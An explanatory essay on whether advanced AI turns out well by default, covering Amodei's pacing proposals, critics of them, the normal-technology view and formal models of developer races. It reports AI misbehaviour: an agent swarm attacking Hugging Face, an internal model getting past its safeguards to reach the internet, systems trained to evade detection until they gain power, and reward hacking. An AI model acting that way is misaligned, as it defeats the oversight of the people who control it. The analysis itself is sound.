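# Whether advanced AI turns out well by default, and what can steer its pace and direction

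## What "default", "gradual" and "steering" mean here

People who build and study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will turn out well and how much anyone can do to affect the outcome. Some expect markets and ordinary caution to produce a good result. Others expect disaster whatever developers and governments do. Many think the outcome depends on deliberate choices, such as how fast companies build more capable systems, which safeguards they finish first and what the law requires of them. Steering is deliberate action that changes the speed, order or safety of AI development from what it would otherwise be.

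By late 2026 the leading developers were asking for some steering. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on what builders and societies do, and that the right choices could make it very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The second claim, that the right choices could make the risk very small, is much stronger than the first, because choices might change the risk a good deal and still leave it large.

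Amodei uses "steer" for direction only and treats slowing down as a separate task. The wider sense given above covers both.

### Who builds frontier models, and what people fear

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few companies can build one because it takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) include senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at the smaller firms Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

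With leads that short, speed matters a lot. A company that has the best model for three months can use that time to win customers and recruits, and can use the model to help build the next one. Amodei called a six-week delay in training "very substantial". OpenAI said that its own pause in September hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Some motives for speed are not financial. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull its rivals harder towards safer practice, and he does not want authoritarian states to get powerful AI first.

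A further reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It is "full" when no human takes part. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that partial self-improvement had sped up the whole field since about the summer of 2026. He said current models cannot yet achieve full self-improvement but may in the near future.

The harms that people fear differ in who or what does the damage:

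- Loss of control: AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them, and nobody can stop them. Amodei's example is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small. He worries about a swarm with the same faults and greater ability.
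- Misuse: people turn AI to cyberattacks or bioterrorism.
- Economic disruption: work changes faster than workers and institutions can adjust.
- Concentration of power: AI allows a government, a company or a small group to do without the cooperation of everyone else. Amodei has authoritarian states in mind. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries about the remedy as well, since officials would hold a kill switch over AI and large companies would help to write the rules.

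Alignment is how far an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. It bears most directly on loss of control. A model that does exactly what its user wants does not protect against a user who wants a weapon, and it could be very useful to a dictator. Alignment may not be enough to ensure control either. In a memo quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of the column by VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

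### Two meanings of "default"

"AI will go badly by default" is commonly read in two ways. It can mean that AI will go badly if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, or it can be a forecast that AI will probably go badly, taking everyone's efforts into account. Someone can accept the first claim without making the forecast, just as a doctor can say that an infection is fatal if untreated without predicting that the patient will die.

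The conditional reading is standard in the literature on AI risk. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) states it as a premise called "Inaction": humanity takes no further special action to reduce the risk from superhuman AI. Katja Grace and her co-authors make this assumption because the argument should inform decisions about efforts to reduce the risk, "not because such efforts are unlikely".

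Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, does the same in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* He supposes that companies race to build powerful AI with methods like today's and take no specific countermeasures against the dangers he describes. In that case he calls disaster "likely", which a footnote defines as more than 50/50. A later essay, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, considers what countermeasures might achieve. In it he rejects the view that humanity is doomed if such AI comes soon, and says he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. This is consistent with the first essay, which estimated the risk only for the case where companies take no such countermeasures.

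Suppose now that a campaigner tells an engineer that AI will be a disaster by default. The engineer replies that this is alarmist: companies employ safety researchers, governments have begun to act, and disaster is unlikely. Some invented numbers show how both could be right. Say the chance of disaster is 60% if nobody makes a special effort and 10% if people make a serious one, and say there is an 80% chance that they do. The overall chance of disaster is then

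0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.

The campaigner is talking about the 60% and the engineer about the 20%. They may agree on every number and still argue all evening.

The engineer would be wrong to conclude that special effort is unnecessary, since the 20% is low only because of that effort. If so many people reasoned as he does that the chance of a serious effort fell from 80% to 30%, the overall figure would rise to 45%. Someone who mistakes the campaigner's 60% for a forecast can make the opposite error and give up.

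The three views from the beginning differ over these same two numbers. The case for steering rests on the gap between the 60% and the 10%. An optimist about markets thinks both figures are low, so special effort adds little. A fatalist thinks both are high, so effort achieves little. All three could agree on how hard people will try and still disagree about how much that effort would change. A statement about the default alone doesn't settle that disagreement.

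It remains unclear where ordinary conduct ends and special effort begins. Karnofsky imagines an AI assistant that sends deceptive emails because its owner asked for a cheap television. He expects the company to notice and correct this, as any firm would fix a faulty product. He is concerned about bad behaviour that the developers fail to detect. The default, as he describes it, therefore already includes a fair amount of routine repair, so pointing to such repair does not answer his concern. The word "further" in the AI Impacts premise also makes the default depend on the date. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic has worked with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to the company. This arrangement would have counted as special effort in 2024, but a default measured from December 2026 could include it.

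From here on, "default outcome" has the conditional sense, and a forecast goes by the plain name of "the most likely outcome".

### Development, deployment and safety

Development means building and training a more capable model. Deployment means putting a model to use, inside or outside the company that developed it. The two can move at very different speeds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with law firms. Creating the next large language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt that tool is diffusion. Invention corresponds to development, while innovation and diffusion are part of deployment.

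Fast or slow development can go with fast or slow deployment:

| | Fast deployment | Slow deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast development** | A company trains a stronger model every few weeks and sells each one at once. | A company trains a stronger model every few weeks and keeps most of them in the laboratory. |
| **Slow development** | Nobody trains a stronger model for two years, while hospitals and law firms adopt the existing ones. | Nobody trains a stronger model for two years, and hospitals and law firms hold off as well. |

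Google both developed and deployed models quickly in the autumn of 2026, when it released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Deployment may lag behind development because a company holds a model back or because people are slow to change their habits. OpenAI was referring to those habits when it called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense" in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025).

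That document also comes close to recommending slow development with fast deployment. OpenAI thought AI at roughly the existing level "should diffuse everywhere" with few new rules, and it left open whether the whole field should slow development as systems approached recursive self-improvement. Anthropic slowed both development and deployment in November 2026. It delayed pre-training (the first long stage of training) for its next model from November to January, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

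Internal deployment feeds back into development, because a model that no customer has used may be writing the code for its successor. Anthropic has therefore introduced a waiting period to slow development, during which it does not use a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones for the first 14 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei also proposes that companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and not only at release.

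"Slow down AI" is therefore an ambiguous demand, and the right version depends on which harm one wants to prevent. Job losses depend mostly on how quickly employers adopt AI, so delaying a release gives more time to adjust, even if the laboratories carry on as before. Loss of control can begin before any release. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and a slower launch would not have prevented it.

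### Why gradual is not the same as safe

Change is gradual when capability or use grows in small steps, with time between them. It is safe when the feared harms do not happen. The hope is that gradual change will help make change safe. Amodei believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment. The extra time adds very little safety if companies use it to build more products or governments leave it unused. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had.

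Extra time can be valuable even if the models behave well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Legislatures that move that slowly will struggle with a technology that changes several times a year.

But small steps can still lead somewhere terrible. In a scenario Karnofsky describes, early AI systems misbehave, developers catch them and train the behaviour away, and the number of accidents falls year by year. Most people take this as good news. The slow pace has given them plenty of feedback, but the feedback is misleading because the training has also taught the systems to avoid detection. The systems keep behaving well until they have an opportunity that is too good to miss.

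AI Impacts includes a route with no sudden event, in which AI systems gradually collect power and resources until humans no longer decide what happens. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls dangers that build up in this way "accumulative" and contrasts them with "decisive" ones. Some kinds of speed are also compatible with safety. Rapid adoption of a model that researchers understand well could easily be less dangerous than a cautious trial of one they don't. And a company that develops quickly but releases rarely may disrupt the public more than one that releases each small improvement, because each release exposes people outside the company to several years of change at once.

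The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the sharpest version of the complaint. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thought Amodei's September proposal was like slowing to 50 when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14-day waiting period, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the 50 to 85. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is less scornful but also thinks the plan is far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter.

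Häggström's picture assumes a cliff, a level of capability beyond which mistakes cannot be undone. If there is one, slowing down helps only to the extent that somebody uses the extra time to find out where it is or to improve our ability to stop before it. If the danger comes mainly from change that outruns people's ability to adapt, slowing down is useful in itself. The four feared harms probably differ in this respect. Economic disruption looks much more like a problem of pace, and loss of control more like a cliff.

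## Whether good outcomes come without special effort

The value of steering AI depends on how it would turn out otherwise, and people who study that question disagree widely. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a small, vocal group who think human extinction is the default outcome. Others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth studying, and some doubt that the danger is large enough to justify studying it. Another view, which doesn't fit neatly into this division, is that humanity will survive but have a much worse future than it could have had.

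### Catastrophe despite countermeasures

The 2024 report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* makes the gloomy case in detail. It uses "default" more broadly than usual. Developers in its scenario do take significant countermeasures, and the only thing missing is a fundamental advance in how people build AI. The report considers systems that can do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Its argument runs roughly like this:

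1. People can specify such work only by its outcome. One can write out the steps for baking a cake, but nobody can write out the steps to a cure for cancer.
2. The obstacles will be new and varied, so memorised solutions won't do. The system has to work out for itself which actions lead to the outcome, and in practice that makes it goal-directed.
3. It must pick up new facts and skills on the way, so its abilities will drift from those it had when developers tested it.
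4. Developers train AI on its outward behaviour. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, so training does not settle which goal the system ends up with.
5. A system that can solve problems of this size could probably also get past realistic security, and most of the goals it might then pursue would be disastrous for people.

Powerful AI built with current methods will probably pursue goals nobody wanted, and catastrophe will follow. This does not require a superintelligence, an AI vastly more capable than any human.

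The obvious countermeasure, having AI do the alignment research, would require an AI that is already dangerous, according to the report. To be useful, the AI would have to speed up the research something like thirtyfold, which would take new mathematics, large experiments and a great deal of engineering. That makes alignment research one of the hard tasks in the argument.

Critics have objected most strongly to the step from behaviour to goals. In their survey, Bales and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will constrain the goals of future systems, so those goals won't be random. A learner driver could in principle infer many bizarre rules that fit everything her instructor said, yet nearly everyone just learns to drive. Eric Drexler, another critic in the survey, questions the preceding step in the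 argument, arguing that people can build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind.

Defenders reply that training already goes wrong in this way. In one experiment that Bales and colleagues describe, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept picking them up in places with no monsters. Another system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles to collect them and never finished the race. These toy systems show that training can instil the wrong goal, but they give little evidence of how often that would happen in a system that does serious science, or how bad the goal would be.

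The report is also more tentative than its title suggests. Its authors are fairly confident of most individual claims, but they think some sections probably contain mistakes that could plausibly change the conclusions dramatically. They also concede that control would become much easier if people could fully understand a system's internal reasoning, though they don't expect this without significant advances or luck.

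### Risk that depends on choices

Progress on reading a model's internals depends partly on how much effort developers put into it, and Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on this and several other choices. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well they are tested. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back (or the law will make them) when something looks wrong. Amodei adds that AI itself will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 also think such choices matter, at least about pace, since there would be little point in asking for a different pace if it made no difference.

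The mechanisms on Amodei's list are good evidence that the risk varies with what people do, but much weaker evidence for his further claim that it can become very small. Mowshowitz's complaint about assertion has force against this further claim. He thinks Amodei is committed to the belief that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers could make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he can't find any explanation of why Anthropic could build far more powerful systems safely, or of how Amodei would find out if it couldn't.

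The second gap matters more, because Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That promise is only as useful as the company's ability to recognize when it can't. If a model behaves well whenever its developers are watching, they may never realize that it is unsafe.

Amodei wants developers to slow down, outsiders to check their work and the law to require risk assessments, so he isn't asking anyone to take safety on trust indefinitely. These measures should produce the evidence that Mowshowitz says is missing, whether or not it turns out to be reassuring. That is a good reason to try, but it doesn't justify much confidence about how the attempt will turn out.

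### Mild outcomes from ordinary incentives

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think that very little special effort is necessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions decide what the technology does and that its effects arrive over decades, but they don't consider it trivial.

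Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between capability and power. A very capable system can do little damage until somebody gives it access to things that matter. Organisations are slow to do so and normally want to see a system perform reliably in less critical work first. Firms also have their own reasons to keep control because, in the essay's words, "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Where buyers can't judge safety for themselves, regulators can step in. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society does not need drastic intervention or a technical breakthrough to stay in control of AI.

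Their example is a robot that someone sends to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it takes the order too literally, it may break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners will then shut it down and redesign it, and nobody will put it in charge of anything larger. Engineers don't need perfect alignment to keep a system safe. They can audit it, monitor it, give it only the access it needs, and build in circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

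This is a forecast of the most likely outcome, and it assumes there will be ordinary regulation. It is mild only compared with extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the usual harms of powerful technology under capitalism, such as inequality and the loss of jobs in particular occupations, and they also worry about surveillance and the erosion of democracy.

The best evidence that buyers reward reliability comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, by reputation the most careful of the large developers, pulled ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the cause, but a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so buyers alone don't explain the outcome. They give social media as a counterexample, because competition pushed companies towards feeds with more algorithmic recommendations and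 the market did little to correct the harm. They explain the difference partly by how easy the harm is to attribute, since everyone can see a car crash but researchers still argue about what a feed does to its users. Market discipline should therefore work best against AI failures that are visible, that people can trace to a product, and that the company can survive and learn from.

A catastrophe could fail all three conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a reckless company's eventual failure would be little consolation if it took civilisation down with it. Bales and colleagues argue that even a greedy company has reason to invest in safety, because a catastrophe would be bad for business, but that good motives don't help if the misbehaviour is hard to foresee. The robot with the paperclips fails early and in public, but a system that behaves well until it has enough power would pass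 the same tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect advances in AI to help with detection as well as with deceit. They may be right, but the outcome then depends on detection keeping up, which the market can't guarantee.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful adopters, such as hospitals that buy specialised prediction tools, even though the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites the Grok chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that, by the project's account, nobody had tested. Its developer took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it for facts. Doctors, meanwhile, use ChatGPT in clinical decisions whether or not their hospital has approved it.

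One can answer that a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision herself. Narayanan also said in a 2026 conversation, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks separate more capable AI from large effects, good or bad. This answer seems fair for most of the economy.

It is weaker for the adopters that the AI Futures Project considers most important: governments, armed forces and the AI companies. *AI as Normal Technology* does not cover military AI. The companies face little regulation, are already skilled users and don't have to wait for cautious customers. OpenAI's pause in September was roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but it came after an internal model had got past its safeguards, and that failure was small enough to survive.

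Their optimism about control also rests on a prediction they made in 2025, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Being wrong about persuasion would weaken their argument much more than being wrong about forecasting, because an AI that could talk its supervisors into things would be much harder to supervise.

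### Whether a superintelligence would be good anyway

A different kind of optimist thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if people can reconsider whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence could too, and it would see that filling the universe with paperclips is not worthwhile. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, developers could not easily get high intelligence without some morality.

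In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung replies that a machine can know what is right without caring about it. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips might write excellent ethics papers. It could also reconsider its goal, but it would have no reason to change it, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. Dung is defending Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

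Häggström set out a more formal argument in 2018. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that moral internalism is true, meaning that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motive to do it. If so, a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it. Specialists take these premises seriously. In a 2020 survey, 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths and 41% towards internalism, though Dung notes that those who believe in objective moral truths are less likely to believe in internalism.

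Dung points out that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and accepting it does not make anyone behave well. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, the internalist concludes that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

Dung's positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results over others. Developers can train a system to excel at almost any goal they can turn into a reward, even a pointless one. He leaves open whether this still holds for the broad range of real-world abilities a superintelligence would need. If those abilities require particular goals, Railton's idea would regain some plausibility. Dung doesn't show that terrible goals are likely, but he does show that a superintelligence could have them, which is enough to make relying on its good character unwise.

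### Survival in a poorer future

Even if AI obeys its owners and nobody is killed, people could still lose control of where civilisation is going. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and the philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) both consider the possibility that humanity survives but gets much less than it could have had. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the extreme case, permanent human disempowerment, as one in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to get it back. People might still be alive, and even prosperous.

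Gradual disempowerment is the slow route to that condition. For example, two freight companies might use AI to set prices and choose routes. One has a manager approve every decision, and the other lets the system run and checks the results once a month. The second company is cheaper and takes the first one's customers, until the first drops its manager too. Each company made a sensible choice, though nobody wanted managers to lose control of freight. The same could happen in banks, ministries and armies. *AI as Normal Technology* concedes part of this argument, namely that if humans must approve every decision, they either become a rubber stamp or lose to a less safe competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper forms of oversight, such as audits and monitoring, to fill the gap.

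Competition may also select among the AI systems themselves. Companies will try many versions, copy the ones that earn the most and drop the rest. If a version that bends rules or resists interruption earns more, it will spread, even if most developers would prefer a gentler one. Biological evolution can take thousands of years to change a population noticeably, but AI generations could follow each other very quickly. One careful developer does not solve this problem, because its well-behaved systems can lose to a competitor's.

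Alignment does not guarantee a good outcome either. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz describes a debate in late 2026 about "handoverism", the idea of handing the future to AI. He opposes it, as do many of the people he cites. But he thinks that once a superintelligence exists, even an aligned one, there will be very strong pressure to hand over control, because every known alternative looks worse in some way. Some critics accuse Anthropic of planning a handover. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has no plan at all, and notes that Amodei replied at length to the latest accusations.

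There is a decent case against this pessimism. Competition is old, and for the last few centuries lives have mostly improved alongside it. Ruthlessness does not always win, since people prefer to deal with those they can trust. Societies can also take back what they delegate. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves stress that delegation alone proves nothing as long as people keep effective decision rights and can replace the systems they rely on.

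The usual reply is that competition served people because companies and governments needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill most of those roles, the past is a weaker guide to the future. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and Sienicki and Sienicki give conditions rather than a probability. The hardest claim to establish is that the loss of power would be permanent. People have recovered lost political power many times, though never from institutions that could run without them.

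### What steering is worth

The gap between the outcome with special effort and the outcome without it can be written as a formula, with V for the value of steering:

V = P(good outcome | steering) − P(good outcome | no steering)

All the figures below are invented:

| Suppose that ... | Chance of a good outcome without steering | Chance with steering | Value of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary incentives are enough | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
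| catastrophe comes despite countermeasures | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| choices largely decide the outcome | 40% | 80% | 40 points |

An optimist and a pessimist about AI can agree that steering isn't worth much. If the optimist already sees a 95% chance of a good outcome, even perfect steering could add only five percentage points.

Someone who is unsure which case is real can average the value of steering over all three. Suppose she gives the optimist and the pessimist a 40% chance each of being right, and gives 20% to the view that choices decide the outcome. Steering is then worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 40 = 10 points, and eight of those come from the case she thinks least likely. So she can want some steering without being convinced by Amodei, as long as she thinks he might well be right.

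A policy with a low value in the table may still be worthwhile. Cutting the chance of human extinction by two percentage points could justify spending a great deal, although one would have to weigh this against the drawbacks, including any delay to new medicines. The pessimist's number also depends on which ways of steering AI are available. *Without fundamental advances* is pessimistic about current methods, but its authors hope to direct research towards approaches that would still work for extremely powerful systems. If such research succeeded, 8% would be much too low.

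The answer also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Someone might put the chance of human survival at 95% and the chance that people still direct their own civilisation a century later at 40%. Security measures that stop an AI from seizing power would raise the first probability but might not raise the second. Anyone who worries mainly about gradual disempowerment will want different measures, such as rules that keep human decision-makers able to overrule and replace the systems they depend on.

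Narayanan and Kapoor would probably refuse to fill in the table. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. They think research may likewise show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. *At a glance* still lists their 2024 essay "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" among their foundational essays.

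Narayanan and Kapoor also think that steering can do more harm than good. Limits on who may have powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, they would concentrate power in a few companies and deprive defenders of useful tools. Open models would make society more resilient against ordinary misuse, but could let a dangerous superintelligence loose. Compromising between such policies doesn't remove the conflict. But Narayanan and Kapoor think greater transparency reduces risk whichever view of AI is right.

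## How competition pushes developers to trade safety for speed

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to take care because badly controlled AI makes a bad product. A race can weaken that motive. If the first company to build a very powerful system gains far more than the second, each company has a reason to skip precautions that take time. It has a further reason if it suspects its rivals are skipping theirs. This can lead to a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals might, even if none of them is reckless or misjudges the danger.

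Several economists and philosophers have built formal models of races between AI developers. These models can help us work out which conditions make a race worse, but we can't use them to estimate how dangerous AI is, because the modeller has to assume the level of danger.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early model that later authors still cite (a journal version followed in 2016). It works like this:

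1. Each team has a capability c, which chance picks from the range between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Precautions therefore hold a team back.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
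5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 the team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in ability, so a small reduction in safety can decide the race.

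Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The answer depends on what the teams know. With n teams, the safety levels are:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins with s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second.

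Where a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions.

In an example with µ = 2 and e = 1, chance gives team A a capability of 1.4 and team B 0.8. If neither team knows either capability, both choose total safety, and A wins without any risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.7 and B chooses 0.4. A still wins, but with a 30% chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, A chooses a safety level of 0.6, equal to its lead, and the risk rises to 40%. If A were any more careful, B could win by dropping nearly all its precautions, and it would do so because at this level of enmity it has nothing to lose.

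Knowing a rival's capability can also reassure the leading team. If B's capability had been 0.3, A would have seen that it was far enough ahead to take every precaution. But close races are common enough that this knowledge raises the risk overall. Averaged over the capabilities that chance might give the two teams, the risk is zero with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information.

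### More rivals, more enmity, more information

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The no-information case shows most simply why extra teams matter. Suppose one of two equally careful teams lowers its safety by one percentage point. Its chance of winning rises by half a point, but its risk of causing a disaster if it wins rises by one point, and it wins half the time. At total safety and full enmity, the gain and loss cancel out, so neither team cuts safety. With three teams, the gain is the same, but each team wins only a third of the time, so it suffers from its own carelessness less often.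 Each team therefore benefits from cutting safety until it has fallen to two-thirds.

Enmity between teams also encourages risk-taking, because the more a team minds losing, the more risk it will accept for a slightly better chance of winning. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards methods where cutting corners brings little advantage.

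Information about their own and their rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when risks are worth taking. A team that knows it is weak will take risks, and so will a leader that knows its rival is close. Teams with no information can't make that judgment.

The results about rivals and information have exceptions. If ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, adding teams can make the race safer. With µ = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Public information can also be safer than private information when both enmity and µ are low.

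The 2013 paper described AI researchers as close to the state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would lead to it. Companies now release competing models every few weeks and know much more about where they stand, so the last two columns are probably the better guide.

### Racing at a loss

Precautions compete with speed more directly when both need the same staff and chips. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.) They find that when the same total resources are spread across more firms, more of the total goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

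They also find that building AGI has positive expected value for the firm that does it only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, the expected value is negative even for the winner, but the firms race anyway.

A philosophy teacher reports in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* that many students, once they grasp the argument that AI could cause human extinction, first ask why anyone is still building it. Dziuda offers one reason firms continue, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works. If the race will go on without them and a catastrophe would hit everyone, firms that drop out are no safer, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

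This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on the next model. It doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere, because a company that wanted rules to keep out competitors would say the same things.

The critical number also matters for policies that restrict chips. In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. But in an industry with few firms, more resources also make catastrophe less likely, because firms spend some of them on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for having fewer, better-resourced firms, and for a cautious public project. Having fewer firms would benefit the existing leaders, and a model of catastrophe risk leaves out most of the usual objections to monopoly.

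### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

A company might hurry for reasons other than competition, such as wanting revenue sooner. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate such reasons from competition. He models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its compute to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

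Slower capability research gives safety research more time, so in the main scenario an extra month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, H, which is the total danger that builds up over the period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. Gan defines the hurdle as how much a month of delay must lower H before a lab will accept it. A hurdle of 1% means that the month must lower H by 0.01.

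For a racing lab, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize. In the main scenario this comes to about 8.3%, in three parts:

- Discounting supplies 0.25%, because money that comes later is worth less.
- Shared hazard supplies 0.5%. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, since the other two bear the rest.
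- The contest for the prize supplies 7.5%.

If one rule set the same pace for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, only discounting would remain. The hurdle would be 0.25%, and the labs would go much more slowly:

| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
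| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
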